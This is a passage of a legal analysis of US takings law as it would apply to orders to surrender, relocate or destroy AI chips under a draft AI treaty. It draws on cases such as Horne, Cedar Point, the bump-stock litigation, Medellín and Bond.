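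Growers normally ship their crop to a handler, a company that packs and sells raisins. The handler separated out the reserve and paid growers only for the remainder. The committee received title to the reserve and could sell it to exporters or foreign governments, or give it to charity. It spent most of the proceeds on subsidies for exporters. Growers were entitled to whatever remained after the subsidies and the committee's costs. That was less than the cost of producing the crop in one of the two years and nothing in the other.

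Marvin and Laura Horne and their family were raisin growers and handlers. In 2002 they refused to set aside any raisins for the reserve. The government sent trucks to their plant, and the Hornes turned them away. Officials then fined them $483,843.53, the market value of the missing raisins, and added a civil penalty of just over $200,000 for disobeying the order. The Hornes argued that they owed nothing because the reserve was an unconstitutional taking.

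A federal appeals court ruled against the Hornes in 2014. It reasoned that the Takings Clause protected goods less than land, and that the Hornes had not lost all rights in their raisins because they kept an interest in the proceeds. It also treated the reserve requirement as a condition imposed in exchange for an orderly raisin market, and said growers could avoid the requirement by planting something else.

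Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all of this. The Takings Clause protects "private property" without distinguishing between kinds, and he traced the principle to Magna Carta, which forbade royal officers to take corn without paying. Americans had also resented the seizure of their horses and carriages during the Revolutionary War. Roberts wrote that owners know a new regulation may make their goods worthless, but they do not expect the government to carry the goods away. Growers lost the rights to possess, use and dispose of the reserve raisins, so the Court called the program "a clear physical taking".

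The growers' share of the proceeds did not change that conclusion. Once the government has appropriated goods, courts do not ask whether the owner has lost all of their value. The share also depended on decisions by the committee that had taken the raisins. Any money the growers received would count towards the compensation the government owed, but it would not mean that no taking had occurred.

The government also argued that growers didn't have to sell raisins because they could sell their grapes as table grapes or for wine. Roberts answered that selling produce across state lines is an ordinary use of property. The government may regulate such sales, but it can't treat permission to sell as a special benefit and demand 47% of the crop in return. He distinguished a 1984 case in which a pesticide company had to disclose trade secrets to get a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. That distinction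 would matter if Congress required licenses for AI chips.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter on this point, thought that an order is automatically a taking only if it destroys every property right the owner has. The growers still had a right to the proceeds, and had received payments in 42 of the 49 years in which a reserve operated. The Hornes accepted that a simple cap on raisin sales would not automatically be a taking, and she found it odd that the government could therefore stop growers from selling 47% of their crop and leave them with no return on it. Roberts agreed that a cap and a seizure might cost a grower the same amount, but replied that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends".

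Three of the eight justices who found a taking, Stephen Breyer, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, disagreed with the other five about the remedy. They agreed with the government that a lower court should work out what the Hornes would have been owed if they had complied, after deducting the value of the program's benefits to them. Breyer relied on an 1897 case about a highway, in which the Court had allowed a deduction when taking part of a landowner's property made the rest more valuable. Roberts saw no need for another hearing because the government had already valued the raisins when it fined the Hornes for withholding them. The Court cancelled both the fine and the penalty.

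This disagreement could matter a great deal if the government took only some of a firm's chips. Suppose it took 40,000 of the example firm's accelerators at $30,000 each, and the resulting shortage raised the price of the other 60,000 to $40,000. Under Breyer's method, the government could subtract the firm's $600 million gain from the $1.2 billion it owed. The majority doubted that the highway rule covers benefits from a regulatory program, but it did not settle how far the rule extends.

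### Cables, union organizers and inspectors

Roberts relied heavily on *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). Jean Loretto owned an apartment building in New York City, where state law required landlords to let cable television companies install their equipment. A state commission had decided that a one-time payment of $1 to the landlord was reasonable. The cables took up only part of her roof and one side of the building, but the Court held, 6–3, that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small it is and whatever the public gains from it.

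*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) applied a similar rule to people entering private land. A California regulation let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held, also 6–3, that the state had taken a right of access from the farmers. The limits on time and purpose affected only how much the state owed them. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) thought the decision arguably signalled a wider definition of physical takings that might cover other regulations.

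Both cases bear on the inspection regime in MIRI's draft treaty. A camera or monitoring device that the government permanently attaches to a server rack resembles the cable in *Loretto*, and a standing right for foreign inspectors to enter a data center resembles the organizers' access in *Cedar Point*. Roberts said in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, and the government would argue that the same is true of chip inspections. If it lost that argument, the compensation it owed might still be small, since a camera takes up almost no space.

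The companies that house the relocated chips could have larger claims. If the government ordered a data center operator to give up half its floor to other companies' servers, the operator would have a strong claim under *Loretto* for the rental value of the space. The government could therefore owe money to both the chips' owners and the operators of the data centers that receive them.

### Applying the raisin case to the three orders

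A surrender order is the clearest taking. The example firm would lose title and possession, as the raisin growers did, and a promise of remote access or a share of the rental income would reduce the compensation owed but not eliminate the taking. The government would owe payment even if the chips stayed in the firm's building, since handlers sometimes stored the reserve raisins on their own premises for the government's account. The government also couldn't take 30% of the firm's accelerators without payment as a condition of letting it run an ordinary cloud business with the rest.

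In a dispute over relocation, the firm's lawyers would argue that the government had taken possession of the chips, since the firm would need permission to move or sell them. They could cite *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which arose after the government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. The owners kept title and their managers went on running the mines, but the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the property.

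The government would answer that a cloud company's customers never see its chips, so moving them leaves the business much as it was. It could quote Sotomayor, who wrote that she knew of no principle that makes a regulation a physical taking because it requires owners to move their property. Laws often dictate where people may keep explosives or dangerous animals. The government would add that the growers in *Horne* had lost title, whereas the example firm could still sell its accelerators to a buyer who kept them at an approved site. It could also cite a 1958 case in which the Court held that a wartime order closing gold mines was not a taking, because officials had never taken possession of the mines.

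Whether a court finds a taking would depend heavily on who has custody of the chips. If the firm can choose among approved sites, sign its own contract with the operator, send in its own technicians and run its customers' work, a court would probably treat the relocation as a regulation and weigh its burdens against its benefits. The government's case would be strongest for a campus large enough to stay where it is under inspection. The firm's case becomes much stronger if officials assign the site and control the doors and the power supply. Under Article VII of the draft, the chips could end up switched off in official custody. The firm would then have only legal title, which few people would want to buy, and a court would probably call that a physical taking.

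If officials collected the chips and then destroyed them, *Horne* would apply to the collection. This would be true even if the government gained nothing from the scrap, because the Court wrote in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) that a taking depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. An order requiring the firm to destroy its own chips would look more like a ban, and owners often receive no compensation for bans.

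Justice Clarence Thomas raised a different objection in *Horne*, writing only for himself. He thought that the government may take property only if it uses the property or gives the public a legal right to use it. On that view, a program to collect chips and leave them idle might be unlawful no matter how much the government paid. The Court has accepted much broader public purposes, so the objection is unlikely to succeed today.

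### Rent for temporary possession

The government might relocate chips only until better on-chip controls are available. Under *Cedar Point*, a temporary appropriation is still a taking, and Supreme Court decisions from the Second World War established how to calculate the compensation.

In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse where General Motors stored car parts. The company had leased the building in 1928 for twenty years, and the government wanted the space for about one year. A court ordered possession on the day the government filed its petition, and the space was ready eleven days later. The jury awarded $38,597.86, based on the rent for an empty warehouse. General Motors offered to prove that moving its goods had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It still owed its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

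The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that if the government could pay bare rent for a short part of a long lease, it could ruin an owner and call the payment just compensation. The right measure was the price a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted the space temporarily. Such a tenant would consider the cost of moving out, so moving costs were evidence of that price, but the company couldn't simply add them to the compensation. The government had to pay separately for the fixtures it destroyed, but not for lost business or goodwill.

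The Court limited that rule in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), holding that tenants could not recover moving costs if the government took the entire remainder of their leases. An owner who permanently loses a building gets no moving costs either. Chips last only a few years, so if the example firm's relocation were likely to outlast the accelerators, the government could argue that it had taken the firm's entire interest and owed no moving costs. But it would then have to pay the full value of the chips.

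In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry business for the war. Because everyone had known that the taking was temporary, the Court held that the government owed the rent the company could probably have obtained, rather than the change in the property's market value over the occupation. The government owed extra for damage to the machinery beyond ordinary wear and tear. The Court also allowed compensation for lost customers, because the occupation left the company with no way to serve them, whereas General Motors could carry on elsewhere.

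The choice between rent and resale value would affect the example firm too. Suppose the government held its 100,000 accelerators for a year without letting it use them, and their resale value fell by a fifth, or $600 million. If customers pay $2 per accelerator per hour, and $1 of that covers electricity, buildings and staff, each chip would earn $1 an hour, and together they would earn about $876 million over the year. The firm would ask for rent and, citing *Kimball Laundry*, for the loss of customers who had moved to a competitor. It could also argue for dismantling and reinstallation costs, because any owner who rented out equipment for a year would want the price to cover them.

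If the firm kept full remote use of the chips, its claim would be much smaller, perhaps little more than the cost of the move, the time the chips were offline and any damage in transit.

### Market value and government demand

For a permanent taking, the normal measure is market value on the day the government takes the property. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court decided how to measure compensation when the government's own demand has raised that value. Cors bought a worn-out tug, built in 1895, from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875. He spent another $5,699.78 on repairs, and in October the government requisitioned the boat to heat fuel oil for warships. It offered him $9,000. He took 75% of the offer, as the statute allowed, and sued for a total of $20,000.

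The Court of Claims put the market value at $15,500 and found that wartime harbor traffic and the government's need for vessels had together added $5,000 to the price. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the government does not have to pay for value that its own special demand has created, which Justice William O. Douglas called "hold-up value". The lower court had to work out how much of the increase came from that demand. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that a shortage raises the price for every buyer, and that nobody could separate the government's share from the rest of the wartime economy. The rule is still in force, though his objection about the evidence has some merit.

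*Cors* would help a government that collects chips from many owners. If it bought accelerators from smaller companies first and this raised the price to $40,000, the example firm could not insist on the higher price. Douglas excluded increases caused by the government's need for the goods, by earlier takings of similar goods, or by a taking that people reasonably expect. An increase caused by ordinary demand for AI would still count toward compensation.

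*United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950) concerned payment for goods under wartime price controls. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a company that had held pepper for years, hoping for a higher price. The legal maximum was 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, and the Court of Claims awarded 15, partly because the company could have kept the pepper until the controls ended. The Supreme Court limited payment to the legal maximum, which cut the award from about $114,000 to about $50,000.

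Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the ceiling was the only price most owners could get, and that paying more to those who held out would reward them for refusing to sell to the government in wartime. The company said the pepper had cost it 12.7 cents a pound, but Black held that an owner's costs do not affect compensation. If the example firm had paid $40,000 per accelerator during a shortage, it would still get only the market price.

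The pepper case gives the government better support for a low legal price than the gold cases do, because pepper is not money. If Congress capped all sales of accelerators at $20,000, the government could offer the example firm $2 billion and cite the 1950 decision. But the wartime law required ceilings to be "generally fair and equitable" and let courts review them, and people actually bought and sold at those prices. Black also allowed for exceptions when a ceiling imposed an unusual hardship on one owner. A cap that Congress passed only to make the chips cheaper to collect would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

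### When a treaty cuts the price first

A chip treaty would probably reduce the value of accelerators before anyone collected them. Suppose the federal government announces the treaty on January 1 and a ban on the largest training runs starts on July 1. Later that year Congress bars owners from selling chips to anyone except approved sites, and the example firm must surrender all its chips on December 31. The prices below are invented and assume that without the treaty the chips would have lost a fifth of their value through ordinary aging.

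| Date and assumption | Price per chip | Bill for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 of the previous year, before the announcement | $30,000 | $3.0 billion |
| July 1, after the training ban | $18,000 | $1.8 billion |
| December 31, day of surrender | $6,000 | $0.6 billion |
| December 31, ignoring the resale ban | $16,000 | $1.6 billion |
| December 31, ignoring the whole treaty | $24,000 | $2.4 billion |

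The government would start from the usual rule and offer $600 million. It would argue that the two bans were regulations, that owners must bear the losses from a valid regulation, and that the pepper company also had to accept a price held down by law. It could add that the Court in *Horne* relied on the raisins' actual market value and refused to consider what they would have fetched without the government's program.

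The firm would cite *Cors* to argue that if the government need not pay for value its own demand created, it should not benefit when its own program destroys value. Congress took this approach to land in a 1970 statute that requires federal agencies to ignore any rise or fall in value that a project causes before they buy. The statute doesn't cover goods or give owners a right to sue, but it suggests what Congress considers fair. The firm could also point out that the Court in the pepper case was willing to depart from market value where using it would cause "manifest injustice".

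The firm has the stronger argument about the resale ban if Congress passed it mainly to prepare for the surrender. The training ban is harder for the firm because it would have its own purpose and would lower the value of every large cluster, including those the government never collected. But if the ban and the surrender are articles of the same treaty, the firm can argue that they form one project. No decision clearly settles the question, so the $800 million difference between the last two rows of the table remains in dispute.

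Congress could avoid that lawsuit by setting the valuation date in the statute. It can pay more than the Constitution requires, so it could use the price on the day before the announcement, with or without a deduction for the chips' age. Using that date would cost the government more, but it would give owners less reason to sell their chips abroad or hide them while the price was falling.

### Compensation after the taking

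The Takings Clause does not require payment in advance, so courts usually refuse to halt a taking if the owner can obtain the money later. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets owners sue the United States for payment in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. The owner must show that an authorized official took the property, and a judge then decides its value. Interest normally runs from the date of the taking.

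An injunction is still possible if the official had no authority, as in the steel case, or if Congress has closed off any chance of payment. The Hornes instead disobeyed the order and raised the Takings Clause as a defense when the government tried to collect the fine. The Court held that they did not have to pay the fine first and sue for the money afterwards. The example firm could do the same if a statute required it to give up its chips without payment and fined it for refusing, but it would owe the fine if a court later decided that the order was only a regulation.

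Lawsuits of this kind are slow. The government requisitioned Cors's tug in 1942, and seven years later the Supreme Court sent the case back for more findings. The pepper company waited nearly six years, and the Hornes won thirteen years after they first refused to hand over their raisins. A statute can reduce the harm from delay by requiring the government to pay part of the money at once, as the tug statute did. If the example firm took 75% of a $600 million offer, it would have $450 million on the day it surrendered its chips. If it eventually won $2.4 billion, it would have waited years for the other $1.95 billion, and its foreign competitors might have bought several generations of new chips in that time.

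The Treasury normally pays judgments and settlements against the United States from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that doesn't require a new vote by Congress. But officials can't use the fund to buy chips, and federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. If Congress authorized a surrender program without funding it, officials could not pay owners on delivery, and every owner would have to sue to be paid.

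An appropriation would let officials pay when the chips arrive, but it would not determine how much the Constitution requires them to pay. If Congress set aside $600 million for the example firm and a court later valued the chips at $2.4 billion, the government would still owe the difference. Since 1931, Congress has let agencies that take land deposit their estimate of the price with a court and receive title at once, while the parties argue about the final figure. A chip statute could use the same procedure.

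## Gun-accessory bans and orders to destroy without payment

The growers in the raisin case won because the government had claimed their raisins for its own program. A government that only wanted to eliminate AI chips could order owners to destroy them and argue that it had taken nothing. The federal government has made that argument about bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The courts have not settled the question.

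### The 2018 bump-stock rule

On October 1, 2017, a gunman using rifles fitted with bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded about 500 at a concert in Las Vegas. Federal law has banned the possession of machine guns since 1986, except those lawfully owned before then. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the ban, had issued ten letters between 2008 and 2017 concluding that various bump stocks were not machine guns. One letter covered a device from the manufacturer whose products the gunman used.

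After the shooting, ATF reversed its position. Its rule *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* (2018), published that December, classified the devices as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or leave them at an ATF office. Anyone who knowingly kept one after March 26, 2019, committed a crime. The Department of Justice (2018) announced that "no compensation will be provided".

ATF estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and about 520,000 bump stocks since 2010, according to the Inquirer's *Trump administration moves to ban bump stocks*. Nobody knew the exact number, because the devices had no serial numbers. The agency valued the lost property at $102.5 million and put the cost of disposal at $9.4 million. The example firm's accelerators alone are worth nearly 30 times as much as the bump stocks.

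### Why the owners lost in *McCutchen*

Roy McCutchen and a Kentucky gun shop destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation. In 2019 the trial court dismissed the case under the police power, the government's general authority to protect public health and safety. It reasoned that the government had banned a dangerous item and had not taken property for public use.

In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit affirmed the dismissal for a different reason. The court reasoned that the owners' title had always been subject to the 1986 ban, so they had never had a right to keep a machine gun. The ban was older than any of the bump stocks, Congress had authorized officials to interpret it, and the owners had accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that the new interpretation was valid. ATF's earlier letters did not help them, because the agency's public handbook warned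 that it could correct its classifications.

That reasoning offers the government little help with chips. No law banned the example firm from possessing accelerators when it bought them. The Federal Circuit also stressed that the machine-gun ban described particular devices by how they work, unlike a statute that states only a broad goal. The Defense Production Act's general aim of promoting national defense would hardly count as an implicit limit on the firm's title.

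The court declined to decide whether the police power excuses the government from paying when it newly bans possession of an item, or whether an order to destroy goods can be a physical taking. It also pointed out a difficulty in the trial court's reasoning. The Supreme Court has said that "public use" in the Takings Clause reaches as far as the police power, so if every use of that power were exempt from payment, it is hard to see which takings the government would have to pay for. Judge Evan Wallach agreed that the owners should lose but would have relied on the police power.

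### *Garland v. Cargill* and the revived claims

Other owners challenged the rule itself, and in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court struck it down, 6–3. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The Court held that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition, because its trigger must still reset before each shot. Owners who had obeyed the rule had destroyed their property more than five years earlier.

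The Modern Sportsman, a Minnesota gun dealer, had destroyed 1,479 bump stocks. It lost its compensation case along with McCutchen's, but persuaded the Court of Federal Claims to reopen the case after *Cargill*. The government argued that it had never seized any devices. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2025), Judge Loren Smith answered that "a legal requirement is sufficient" for a physical taking. He compared the order to destroy or surrender the devices, backed by criminal penalties, to the demand for raisins in *Horne*. A month later, in *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a claim proceed, this one by a man who had owned three bump stocks.

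The largest claim comes from Slide Fire, which invented the modern bump stock and says it destroyed more than 85,000 of them, worth between $350 and $1,200 each. At the higher price, the total would be $102 million, almost as much as ATF's estimate for the whole country. Judge Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, allowed this claim to proceed in June 2026. He also let Slide Fire seek the cost of destroying the devices, because the company alleged that an ATF agent had refused to collect them. If so, an unlawful rule forced it to pay for work that the government would otherwise have done.

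Smith also accepted that the rule might have taken Slide Fire's patents, which were useless if nobody could sell the product. That part of the ruling is more doubtful, since a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making an invention, and many lawful bans make inventions impossible to sell. If it survived an appeal, however, companies that design chips, as well as those that own them, could bring claims over a ban on accelerators.

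These rulings let the lawsuits continue but award no money. The courts also didn't rule on the government's best defense, the police power, because the government withdrew that argument after *Cargill*. Smith cited an 1887 Supreme Court statement that this power belongs to the legislature. Congress could still invoke public safety in a statute ordering the destruction of chips.

The revived cases reduce the risk that an owner who obeys an unauthorized order will receive nothing, a risk the steel and gold owners faced. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a case about a pandemic eviction ban, the Federal Circuit held that an unlawful action can still count as authorized if it falls within an official's normal duties. The full court declined to rehear the case in 2025. A Commerce Secretary who misread a chip statute might therefore make the government liable, but it is much less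 certain that a president acting without any statute would.

### Maryland's triggers and California's magazines

State bans have produced the clearest rulings against owners. In April 2018 Maryland banned bump stocks and similar "rapid fire trigger activators", with penalties of up to three years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Existing owners could keep their devices with ATF authorization, but ATF announced that it had no legal power to process the applications.

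In *Maryland Shall Issue, Incorporated v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the owners' takings claim, 2–1. Judge Stephanie Thacker held that the law was not automatically a taking, because owners did not have to hand their devices to the state or anyone else. The Supreme Court had treated a complete loss of value as an automatic taking only for land. The court did not consider the more flexible test for regulations because the owners had not argued it. Judge Julius Richardson dissented on the takings claim because he thought the ban was a classic taking.

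Under Thacker's reasoning, a state may have to pay for a device it collects but not for one it makes the owner destroy, even though the owner loses the same property either way. Smith reached the opposite conclusion about the federal rule, though that rule expressly let owners surrender the device instead of destroying it, and Maryland's did not.

California gave owners more options when, in 2016, its voters banned the possession of ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Owners could take their magazines out of the state, sell them to a licensed dealer, hand them to the police or permanently alter them to hold fewer rounds. A federal judge suspended the ban in 2017, partly because he thought it was probably a taking. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held, by seven votes to four, that the ban was not a taking, because the state acquired nothing and owners could alter,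 move or sell their magazines. It did not rule out a claim by an individual owner for whom those options were worthless. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2022 so that the Ninth Circuit could apply a new test for gun rights, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban again in 2025.

The value of an owner's options matters more than their number. A California owner could sell a magazine to a dealer, or alter it and keep using it. A bump-stock owner had two options, but both meant losing the bump stock without payment.

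### Breweries, cedars, eagle feathers and oil depots

The public-danger argument goes back at least to *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the source of the statement that Smith noted. Kansas banned the making of beer, and Peter Mugler's brewery, which had been worth $10,000, was worth no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a ban on a harmful use of property is not a taking. Because Mugler kept his building and equipment, his case supports a ban on large training runs better than it supports destroying the machines.

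*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) goes further. A Virginia official ordered Miller to cut down the ornamental red cedars on his land because they can carry a fungus that does them little damage but harms nearby apple trees. The state let him keep the timber and allowed him $100 for the cost of removing the trees, but paid nothing for their value as living trees. The Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples and could save the one that mattered more to the public.

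*Miller* is the best precedent for destroying chips without payment, since the owner had planted the trees lawfully and done nothing wrong. The government could argue that a threat to human life is far more serious than a threat to apples. The example firm would answer that an infected cedar endangered any orchard nearby, whereas an accelerator is dangerous only when used in certain ways, which inspectors can monitor. MIRI's draft treaty supports the firm's argument because it would keep most chips running under supervision.

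*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned a federal ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those made before the birds were protected. The Court found no taking, because the owners could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. A ban on reselling accelerators would probably survive for the same reason, as long as the example firm could keep using its own.

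The necessity exception covers emergencies. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil depots belonging to American companies so that the enemy could not use them. The government later paid for the companies' fuel and vehicles but not for the depots. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Court held, 7–2, that the government did not owe compensation for the depots. If soldiers destroyed a data center to stop a dangerous AI training run that was hours from completion, the owner could likewise expect no compensation. A treaty that gives governments 120 days to collect chips does not create that kind of emergency.

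### The *Penn Central* factors

If an order is neither a physical taking nor within one of these exceptions, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that this was not a taking, since the owners could still run the station at a reasonable profit.

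Owners rarely win takings claims on economic impact alone. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking, although the brickmaker claimed that it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. A proportional loss would reduce the value of the example firm's chips from $3 billion to $225 million.

The firm's argument about expectations is stronger, because it bought the accelerators lawfully while the government was encouraging investment in data centers. But governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and proposals to limit AI development are well known, so a court might find that a recent buyer should have foreseen some regulation, though it would be harder to find that the buyer should have foreseen an order to destroy the chips.

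The third factor would probably favor the government if its rule only limited training runs, because that resembles ordinary safety regulation, but it would favor the firm if officials ordered the firm to destroy working machines that hospitals or universities could still use.

### Australia paid

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to buy the banned guns from their owners. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns in 1996 and 1997 and received more than A$300 million, at prices from a published list. The federal government raised the money by adding 0.2 percentage points, for one year, to the income-tax levy that helps fund public health care.

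Australia's constitution requires federal laws that acquire property to do so "on just terms". This requirement applied less directly to the gun bans, because the states passed them and the constitution does not impose it on states. But the federal government was paying for the program, and compensation removed most of the legal risk. Australian courts also ask whether someone has *acquired* a benefit, not only whether the owner has lost one, so an order that only destroyed chips might not trigger the requirement.

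The buyback is a better model for universities and other small chip owners than for the example firm. If the listed price were only $1,000 per chip too low, the firm would lose $100 million and would probably sue.

When Congress restricted machine guns in 1986, it let people keep those they already owned. Smith observed that it did so partly to avoid a large compensation bill. The same exemption for chips would leave in place the existing stock that a treaty would need to control.

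### Whether "destroy it or move it" is a choice

A legislature hoping to avoid payment might order owners either to destroy their chips or to move them to an approved site at their own expense. The government would argue that dangerous goods get no special protection, and that owners who can still use their chips elsewhere have not had them taken. Owners would reply that the chips were lawful when they bought them, that no earlier ban limited their title, and that the chips remain useful to the state. If the government plans to run the chips itself or sell time on them, it would struggle to justify destroying them as a nuisance.

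It is better to ask what the firm's chips would earn after the move. Suppose each accelerator rents for $2 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. If the new site adds 20 cents an hour to that cost, the firm still earns 80 cents, and a court would probably treat the order as regulation. If inspectors also cap the chips' speed and customers will then pay only $1 an hour, the firm loses 20 cents on every hour it sells. It would then earn nothing whether it moved the chips and switched them off or destroyed them.

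If approved sites have room for only 60,000 of the firm's 100,000 accelerators, the firm cannot save the other 40,000, and the order requires it to destroy $1.2 billion of property. A statute would be much easier to defend if the duty to destroy began only after the government had offered the owner a place for the chips or a fair price for them.

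## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the statute that applies it in the United States

Congress could write all of these terms into a statute. Even after the Senate had approved a chip treaty and the president had ratified it, Article V of MIRI's draft would almost certainly not by itself oblige the example firm to move its 100,000 accelerators. Officials might argue that it would, because the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, "the supreme Law of the Land". The best guide to what Congress would have to add is the statute it passed for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons.

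### Whether a ratified treaty could bind the example firm

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court explained when a treaty counts as domestic law. A Texas court had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police never told him he could have the Mexican consulate notified, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the ruling, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused.

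The Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratifies it on those terms. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. The only remedy the Charter offers against a state that disobeys is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

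Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that a treaty's silence on whether it needs a statute proves little, because countries have different rules on the question. He would have considered practical questions, such as whether judges could apply the treaty's promise without further decisions by lawmakers. A chip treaty would do badly on that test too, because someone would have to pick the sites, find the money and decide whose chips move first.

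Because the draft puts its duties on states, a court following *Medellín* would very likely conclude that the firm had no duty to move anything until Congress acted. The president also could not impose that duty alone. Roberts reasoned that ratifying a treaty on the understanding that it has no domestic effect implicitly forbids the president to give it that effect alone, which put Bush's directive in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. A president could still comply by other lawful means, such as buying chips with money Congress had already provided.

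Negotiators could try to avoid the problem by stating that the treaty binds owners directly, but they would still need Congress to fund it and to make violations a crime. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, which require the House as well as the Senate. The House has insisted on its role since 1796, when George Washington asked it to fund the Jay Treaty with Great Britain. As Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in his concurrence in *Bond v. United States*, representatives argued for a month about whether they could refuse, then approved the money by three votes. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each member to forbid people under its jurisdiction to do what the Convention prohibits, including by "enacting penal legislation". A chip treaty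 that bound owners directly would therefore give them a duty that prosecutors could not enforce until Congress passed a criminal statute.

No treaty could deprive the firm of its constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try two American women by court-martial for killing their husbands, servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. The military had tried them under agreements with those countries. Justice Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress "from the restraints of the Constitution", and courts have since treated that as settled. Even if the parties to a chip treaty agreed that owners would receive no compensation, the Takings Clause would still apply to an American taking. Foreign inspectors at the firm's data centers would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects people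 and businesses from unreasonable searches.

### The poisoning in *Bond*

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband had fathered the child of her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Haynes could usually see the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

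Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, a crime that Congress had created to implement the Convention. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the judge sentenced her to six years in prison. The statute defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless the user has a peaceful purpose. An appeals court upheld the conviction, although it acknowledged that under the government's reading, ordinary household chemicals could count as chemical weapons.

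In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to reverse. Roberts wrote for six of them that states normally punish local assaults, and that courts should not read a federal law as replacing the states in that role unless Congress clearly says so. He thought the statute's broad definition was not clear enough. If it covered Bond, it would also cover a parent who poisons the children's goldfish with vinegar. Because he decided that the statute did not cover her, Roberts did not need to decide whether Congress could have punished her under the treaty.

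His rule matters to anyone drafting a chip statute because the traditional state responsibilities he listed include regulating land use, which includes deciding where data centers go. If Congress defined an AI chip as any processor that can train an AI model, the definition would include gaming computers and many phones. A court might then read the law to cover only hardware that an ordinary person would consider dangerous, leaving it unclear whether a university's 20 accelerators counted. Justice Antonin Scalia similarly complained that the majority's reading had made the weapons statute "broad and unintelligible".

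### *Missouri v. Holland* and the commerce power

The question that Roberts avoided goes back to a 1916 treaty in which the United States and Great Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect birds that migrate between the two countries. Federal judges had struck down an earlier law protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's powers. Congress passed a new one to carry out the treaty, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the treaty is valid, so is a statute that is necessary and proper to carry it out.

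Scalia, joined by Thomas, wanted to reject that statement. The Constitution gives the president power "to make Treaties" and lets Congress pass laws that help the president use his powers. In Scalia's view, Congress could therefore pay for negotiators or spies to help make a treaty, but once the treaty exists, Congress must rely on its own listed powers to carry it out. Otherwise, he argued, the federal government could sign a treaty with Latvia on guns near schools and so undo a ruling that Congress may not ban them there. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) describes this as the puzzle commentators have faced since *Holland*.

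Thomas argued separately that treaties may cover only dealings between nations, including those that involve their people and property, and not purely domestic affairs. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with him and would have limited treaties to "matters of legitimate international concern". The government had argued that the Court had never found a law implementing a valid treaty to be beyond Congress's power, and that such a ruling might make other countries trust American promises less.

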